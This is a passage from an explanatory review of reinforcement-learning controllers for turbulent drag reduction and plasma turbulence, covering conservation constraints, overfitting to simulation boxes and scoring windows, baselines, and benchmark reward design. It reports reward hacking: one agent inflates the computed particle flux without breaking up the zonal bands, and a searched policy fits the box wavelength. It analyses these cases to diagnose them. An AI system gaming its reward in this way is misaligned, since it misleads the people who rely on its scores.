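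Vignon and colleagues tested the saving on their ten heaters. The shared policy learned to merge the convection cells, while a conventional agent with ten outputs had not learned an effective policy after the same number of episodes. A shared policy can also be applied to a wall of any size. Cavallazzi and colleagues use the same parameters for 256 patches and for 4,096.

The saving depends on all parts of the wall being statistically alike. *The HydroGym Reinforcement Learning Platform for Fluid Dynamics* (2025), which describes a collection of simulated flows for training controllers, notes that turbulent boundary layers lack this uniformity because they develop along the surface. It suggests training in a periodic channel and then using the policy on the boundary layer without further training.

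Symmetry limits how the actions at different patches relate but leaves their sum free. In a perfectly uniform flow, agents that share a deterministic, memoryless policy all blow or suck equally. Subtracting the mean reduces this uniform action to zero, so the two rules together exclude a wave that the wall generates without input from the flow, like the upstream waves of the 2000s. They still allow a wave that grows out of the irregularities in a turbulent flow, and Cavallazzi and colleagues did find large-scale travelling patterns.

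A controller can also conserve mass without being symmetric, as when the jets on a cylinder settle at constant, unequal flow rates that add up to zero. Some ways of conserving mass conflict with symmetry. Tying neighbouring patches together in fixed pairs would break the symmetry, because a shift by one patch would split every pair. Subtracting the mean preserves it, because shifting the pattern does not change the average.

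### When to use a penalty

*Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* recommends penalising violations of mass or momentum conservation. The best reason to use a penalty rather than a projection is that a projection needs a total that the code can calculate from the actions alone. The sum of the wall velocities in an incompressible flow meets this requirement, but wall power does not, because it depends on the pressure, which the solver finds only after the action. In high-speed flow, the density also varies, so wall velocities that add up to zero can still inject net mass.

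A penalty also lets a controller violate the constraint when doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes. The controller that Wang, Suárez and colleagues tested on a simulated wing included weak uniform suction, which a zero-sum rule would have forbidden.

The main weakness of a penalty is its sensitivity to the chosen weight. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that modest changes in reward weights can produce qualitatively different actuation, and also discusses building invariants into the policy. Markgraf and colleagues saw this sensitivity even with penalties that only supplemented a projection. On a pendulum task, large weights could make TD3 perform significantly worse. A hard constraint has no weight, and it holds during the random exploration at the start of training and in flows the policy was not trained on.

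A conservation constraint restricts only the quantity it fixes. Balancing the jets, for example, did not prevent the shortcut that Jia and Xu found. It is reasonable to fix in code any total that the actions alone determine, unless a useful strategy needs to change it, and to penalize quantities that depend on how the flow responds.

Even then, the actual power used for control may not be the best thing to penalise during training. Cavallazzi and colleagues included wall power in the objective in June but left it out in July. They argue that it is a single total for the whole wall and responds only weakly to any one patch, so it provides a poor gradient for training. They instead penalised large and abrupt actions and checked the result with the full energy budget, which put wall power at 0.23% of pumping power.

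## Controllers fitted to the training box or the scoring window

A controller can conserve mass and account for all the power it uses, yet still earn a score that holds only in its training simulation. The simulated box has a fixed length and each trial lasts a fixed time, and optimizing for a high score can fit the controller to either.

Fukagata, Kern and colleagues encountered fitting to the training box in 2008, when they used an evolution strategy to choose the material properties of a compliant wall, a flexible surface that gives way under the flow. Their simulated channel was 3 half-heights long and 3 wide. Cavallazzi and colleagues report that the best wall reduced drag by about 8% in that channel but increased it in one twice as long. The wall was passive and had no actuators, so uncounted power could not explain the difference.

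The flow in a periodic box must repeat over the box's length. A box of length 3 therefore holds waves of length 3, 1.5, 1 and so on, while a box of length 6 also holds waves of length 6, 2, 1.2 and so on. According to Cavallazzi and colleagues, the short box suppressed large two-dimensional structures that the wall amplified in the longer box. Those structures never appeared during the optimisation, so the score could not penalise a wall that strengthened them.

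### How a small box relaminarises

The minimal flow unit can also make a policy look more effective than it would be in a larger channel, because turbulence dies out more easily in the smaller domain. The unit has room for only one streak, whose neighbours across the periodic boundary are copies of itself. If the controller breaks the cycle that regenerates this streak, no turbulence remains nearby to restart it, and the flow becomes laminar again. In a larger channel, turbulence from other streaks can spread back into a calm patch.

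Once the flow is laminar, the pressure gradient falls to its laminar value and the drag reduction reaches a maximum set by the flow conditions. In the open channel of *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows*, that maximum is 73.9%. Suppose a policy reduces drag by 20% while the flow is turbulent, but the flow in the small box is laminar for 30% of the scoring period. The average drag reduction is then 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 73.9, or about 36%.

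Relaminarising a real channel would be an excellent result, but we shouldn't expect it just because the flow relaminarised in a box with one streak.

### Refinement in a larger channel

In a July 2026 study, Cavallazzi and colleagues measured how much drag reduction a policy loses when only the size of the box changes. Their trained policy reduced drag by 26.8% in the minimal flow unit. In a channel with sixteen times the wall area, the same policy reduced drag by 19.0%, while opposition control reduced it by 22.5%. The Reynolds number, grid spacing, patch size and time between actions were the same in both.

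Some of the loss may come from the choice of policy. The 26.8% is for the saved policy that the researchers deployed, while the average over the last fifty training episodes was 24.3%. Measured from that average, the loss is 5.3 percentage points instead of 7.8.

They then refined the policy in the larger channel with an evolution strategy, which avoids the problem of lost credit by scoring whole episodes. Eight generations of 24 candidates took 19 hours on one graphics processor. The refined policy reduced drag by 25.7%, with most of the gain made in the first generation. The average candidate improved more slowly. Random changes to the weights cut the average drag reduction to 3.2% in the first generation, but it rose to 21.7% by the sixth, evidently because the search had reached a region where such changes did much less damage.

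Before refinement, the wall reacted weakly to the vertical velocity above it, like a poor version of opposition control. Afterwards it reacted mainly to the velocity along the channel, which shows where the streaks are, and the long streaks broke into shorter fragments. The actuation did not settle into a standing wave. This is good evidence that the refined policy responds to the turbulence rather than just repeating a pattern that suits the box.

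The policy also tolerated a small change in sensor height. Because the grids differed, the sensors were about 9.8 wall units above the wall during the search and 13.8 in the final evaluation.

However, the 25.7%, like the 26.8%, was measured in the same channel where the search tuned the policy. Moving to a still larger channel could bring another loss. Cavallazzi and colleagues do not report a test in a larger channel, and all their results are for one Reynolds number.

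### A search on net energy saving alone

The objective in that refinement was drag reduction minus four penalties on the actions. In an appendix, Cavallazzi and colleagues repeat the search with net energy saving alone as the objective, keeping the same starting policy, number of candidates, channel and scoring window. This objective subtracts the controller's true wall power, so a controller can no longer waste energy without lowering its score, as earlier channel controllers could.

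The best score rose from 0.177 in the first generation to 0.286 in the eighth, well above the 0.243 of the search with penalties. The researchers then ran the selected policy from each search for 100 time units, where one unit is the time the mean flow takes to travel one half-height:

| | With penalties | Net energy saving only |
|---|---|---|
| Search score, about 30 time units | 0.243 | 0.286 |
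| Drag reduction, 100 time units | 26.1% | 26.3% |
| Net energy saving, 100 time units | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| Wall power as a share of pumping power | 0.23% | 0.70% |
| Momentum residual | 1.5% | 3.9% |

The higher-scoring policy had lost its lead. It used three times as much wall power, and its actuation had formed a large travelling wave. The length of the channel set the wavelength, whereas a controller that acted on the near-wall turbulence would have matched the scale of the streaks.

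Cavallazzi and colleagues call this a degenerate solution that "scores well and controls nothing". The table supports a milder judgment, since the wave saves almost exactly as much energy over 100 time units as the other policy. The wave is suspect because of its wavelength, since a pattern fitted to a channel 10.68 half-heights long may fail at another length, as the compliant wall did. The appendix reports no test of this.

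The scores in the first row also measure different things. The policy from the search with penalties reduced drag by 25.8% in its scoring window, and subtracting its penalty of 0.015 gives a score of 0.243. Its later score of 0.259 is a net energy saving of 25.9%, with no penalty subtracted. Most of the apparent rise therefore comes from leaving out the penalty, and the policy's performance hardly changed. Both of the other policy's scores are net energy savings, so its fall from 0.286 to 0.258 is real.

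Wall power explains little of that fall. The wave policy uses 0.51% of the uncontrolled pumping power at the wall, and the other policy uses 0.17%. This difference reverses their order, since the wave policy leads by 0.2 percentage points on drag reduction but trails by 0.1 on net energy saving. But ignoring the wave policy's wall power completely would have raised its score by only half a point, and the score fell by 2.8 points. Unless the short window misjudged the wall power by several times its true size, the pumping power must have been unusually low while the search was scoring the policy.

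### Why thirty time units were too few

A large eddy takes about 15.6 time units to turn over, so the scoring window of 29.75 covers fewer than two turnovers. Friction averaged over such a short time depends heavily on which eddies happen to pass. The wall power is also noisy and hundreds of times smaller than the pumping power.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the average over 30 time units has a random error of one percentage point. Such errors shrink with the square root of the averaging time, so reducing this one to 0.1 points would take 3,000 time units per candidate. A search would need roughly that accuracy to tell the two policies apart on this term, because they differ by 0.34 points in wall power. With 192 candidates, the computing time would rise from 19 hours to about ten weeks.

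Choosing the highest-scoring candidate makes the error worse, because a high score can come from a lucky window as well as a good policy. If 24 equally good candidates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score is on average almost two standard deviations too high. A standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points could then produce the whole fall of 2.8 points. Every candidate also started from the same flow, which makes the comparison fairer but allows a policy to exploit features specific to that flow.

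Energy stored in the flow can also make a controller look better in a short trial. The energy budget can omit stored energy only over long times. If the turbulence is weakening, its kinetic energy supplies part of the dissipated energy, so the controller appears to need less power. A drop of u_τ² in the kinetic energy per unit mass, where u_τ is the uncontrolled friction velocity, supplies a fraction 1/T of the uncontrolled pumping power over T time units. That is 3.4% over the scoring window, 1% over 100 time units and 0.2% over 500. The published figures don't show how much of the fall came from stored energy and how much from chance.

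The correct physical objective was therefore not enough, because the search could afford only a poor estimate of it. The objective that worked better was

F = DR − 0.025⟨(Δₜa)²⟩ − 0.05⟨(Δₓa)² + (Δᵧa)²⟩ − 2⟨ā²⟩ − 0.1⟨a²⟩,

where a is the raw action at each patch, between −1 and 1, and ā its mean over the wall. Δₜ is the change from one action to the next, and Δₓ and Δᵧ are the differences between neighbouring patches along and across the channel. The four penalties discourage abrupt changes in time, abrupt changes in space, a non-zero raw mean and large amplitudes. They depend only on the actions, which the code knows exactly at all 4,096 patches, so they need far less averaging than the wall power does.

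None of the penalties includes the length of the box. For a smooth wave with one wavelength along the channel's 64 patches and the greatest possible amplitude, the amplitude penalty deducts 0.05, or five percentage points of drag reduction, and the spatial penalty deducts about 0.02 points. At a third of that amplitude, the wave loses less than 0.6 points in total, unless it travels very fast. The penalties therefore discourage such a wave but do not rule it out.

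### Longer runs, other boxes and balance residuals

The check that takes the least compute is to score hundreds of candidates over short windows during the search, then run only the selected policies for much longer. Over 500 time units, or 32 eddy turnovers, the refined policy of Cavallazzi and colleagues reduced drag by 25.7%, compared with 25.8% in its scoring window. They caution that the ranking may not always hold, because candidates within a generation differ by about as much as one policy's score varies between windows. Starting the long run from a new flow would also test whether the policy depends on the original one.

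Running the simulation for longer in the same box cannot reveal that a policy depends on the box's length. Testing for this requires a box of a different length, and doubling it is not always the best choice. The doubled box admits new waves, which was enough to expose the compliant wall, but every wave that fitted the original box still fits. A travelling pattern with a wavelength of one box length could therefore continue undisturbed, whereas a box 1.5 times as long would force it to change.

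Balance residuals test whether the averages are physically consistent. In a channel with a steady mean flow, the forces on any layer of fluid must cancel on average, so the viscous and turbulent stresses above and below the layer must balance the forward push of the pressure gradient. The momentum residual is the net force left over. Cavallazzi and colleagues attribute the wave policy's 3.9% residual to the large-scale structure in its actuation, which the mean balance has to account for.

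The residual is useful because the search did not optimise it, but it doesn't identify a cause. A slow pattern, too short an average or an error in the code can each leave a force unaccounted for. A small residual doesn't prove that a controller is efficient, since a wave that pumps fluid along the channel also obeys the momentum balance. A balance can verify only terms larger than its own error, so an energy budget that closed to within 1.5% could not confirm a wall power of 0.2%.

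### Baselines with the same budget

A controller may also look effective because the comparison is too easy. *Reinforcement-learning control of turbulence transition in the modified Hasegawa–Wakatani system* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned controller with simple schedules that use the same amount of actuation. The comparison uses a simplified model of plasma in a magnetic field, like that in fusion devices. Turbulence in such a plasma carries particles outwards, while orderly, banded flows called zonal flows reduce this transport.

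In their first task, the agent had to turn turbulence into zonal flow within 150 time units. It set the strength of four actuators, and the code capped the total of strength multiplied by time at 2,400. One baseline kept every actuator at 4. The other started at 8 and fell steadily to 0. All three schedules used the same budget to within 1%:

| Schedule | Total reward | Share of flow energy in zonal flow at the end |
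|---|---|---|
| Learned | −573 | 0.89 |
| Falling from 8 to 0 | −641 | 0.41 |
| Constant at 4 | −731 | 0.96 |

The reward is the negative of the accumulated transport, so the learned schedule allowed 11% less transport than the falling one and 22% less than the constant one. It also did best from each of five starting states not used in training. The share in the last column is a check and is not part of the reward. It began at 0.08, so all three schedules produced zonal flow. The falling schedule produced zonal flow quickly but lost it near the end.

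Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the learned strategy in this comparison is nearly a fixed schedule. It hardly varies with the starting state, and all four actuators follow almost the same curve. The designers also supplied much of the strategy, since the agent could only adjust a preset schedule, which fell from 7.0 to 2.4, by at most 0.8 in either direction. Scaled to the same budget, the preset schedule would fall from about 6 to 2, so it would start strong and keep some strength at the end. Including it as a third baseline would show how much the learning added. The result also rests on a single training run.

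Their second task was to break up a zonal flow and increase the transport. When the reward was the raw particle flux, the agent drove all four actuators to the same extreme. This inflated the electric potential, and therefore the calculated flux, but left the zonal bands intact. Sun and colleagues identified this as reward hacking and changed the reward to the flux divided by the amplitude of the zonal potential. They also filled more than half of the initial training data with the pattern they expected to work, in which the upper and lower pairs of actuators have opposite signs. The agent then held that pattern constant at full strength.

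The corrected reward barely reflects this success, at 0.67 with control and 0.62 without. The zonal share of the energy changed much more, falling from 0.74 to 0.24 with control and staying near 0.71 without it. The raw flux was 1.8 times as high. Measuring something outside the reward is therefore worthwhile even when nobody suspects cheating, because a corrected reward can hide a real effect.

A similar baseline for the channel would be a prescribed wave that uses the same wall power as the learned policy but no sensors. If it saved as much energy, the policy's response to the flow would add nothing.

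### What two benchmark suites build in

Shared benchmarks decide many of these matters for the researchers who use them. HydroGym, released in December 2025, offers more than 60 simulated flows, and FluidGym, which Becktepe and colleagues released in January 2026, offers 13. Both build in the standard conservation constraints, but their main rewards leave out the cost of actuation:

| Flow | HydroGym | FluidGym | Missing from the reward |
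|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | Balanced jets, penalty on lift | Balanced jets or rotation, penalty on lift | Power for the jets or rotation |
| Heated layer | Not included | Fixed mean heater temperature | Separate costs of heating and cooling |
| Turbulent channel | Zero net mass flux, reward for low friction | Zero net mass flux, reward for low friction | Wall power |
| Wing section in FluidGym | – | Zero net mass flux, reward for lift relative to drag | Power for the jets |

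HydroGym's cylinder reward is −|C_D| − ω|C_L|. Because the reward uses the absolute value of drag, a policy that turned drag into thrust would gain nothing by pushing drag below zero. In another HydroGym flow, the agent controls the rotation of three cylinders arranged in a triangle. *The HydroGym Reinforcement Learning Platform for Fluid Dynamics* reports drag reductions of about 90% for this flow and describes the lift penalty as a way to stop policies from exploiting a sideways force. The reward has no term for the power used to turn the cylinders, so the 90% figure is not a net power saving. HydroGym does list net power saving as an objective for some turbulent boundary layers and one type of wing.

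The lift penalty also helps identify failed training that would look successful if judged by drag reduction alone. On FluidGym's hardest two-dimensional cylinder task with jets, a method that learned from gradients passed back through the simulator reduced drag by 26.7% but left a mean lift coefficient of 0.52. Its average reward was −0.34, compared with 1.35 for the best method, which reduced drag by 44.4% with almost no lift.

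FluidGym tests policies more strictly than the 2023 channel study, where every episode normally began from the same flow. It provides separate sets of ten starting flows for training, validation and testing, and Becktepe and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds. Separate test flows make it harder for a policy to succeed by relying on one starting state, but they don't test whether it works in a box of a different size.

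FluidGym has larger boxes for that purpose. In a channel with four times the wall area, policies trained in the small channel performed about as well as opposition control and much better than policies trained directly in the larger channel. Training in a small box can therefore be the better option, even if some performance is lost in the move. For heat convection, the suite includes layers twice as wide, which could show whether the merging of convection cells depends on a narrow box. Becktepe and colleagues did not run their baseline methods on these layers because they considered the results from the narrower ones representative, an assumption that the wider layers could test.

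HydroGym's most demanding transfer test changes the shape of the flow as well as its size. A policy trained only in a channel, and rewarded for reducing friction, controlled the flow over a simulated wing without further training. It reduced friction by about 38% in the controlled region and total drag by 11%, more than opposition control did. A policy fitted only to the length of its training channel would be unlikely to do this. The published percentages don't include the power used for control at the wall, so the net energy saving on the wing is unknown.
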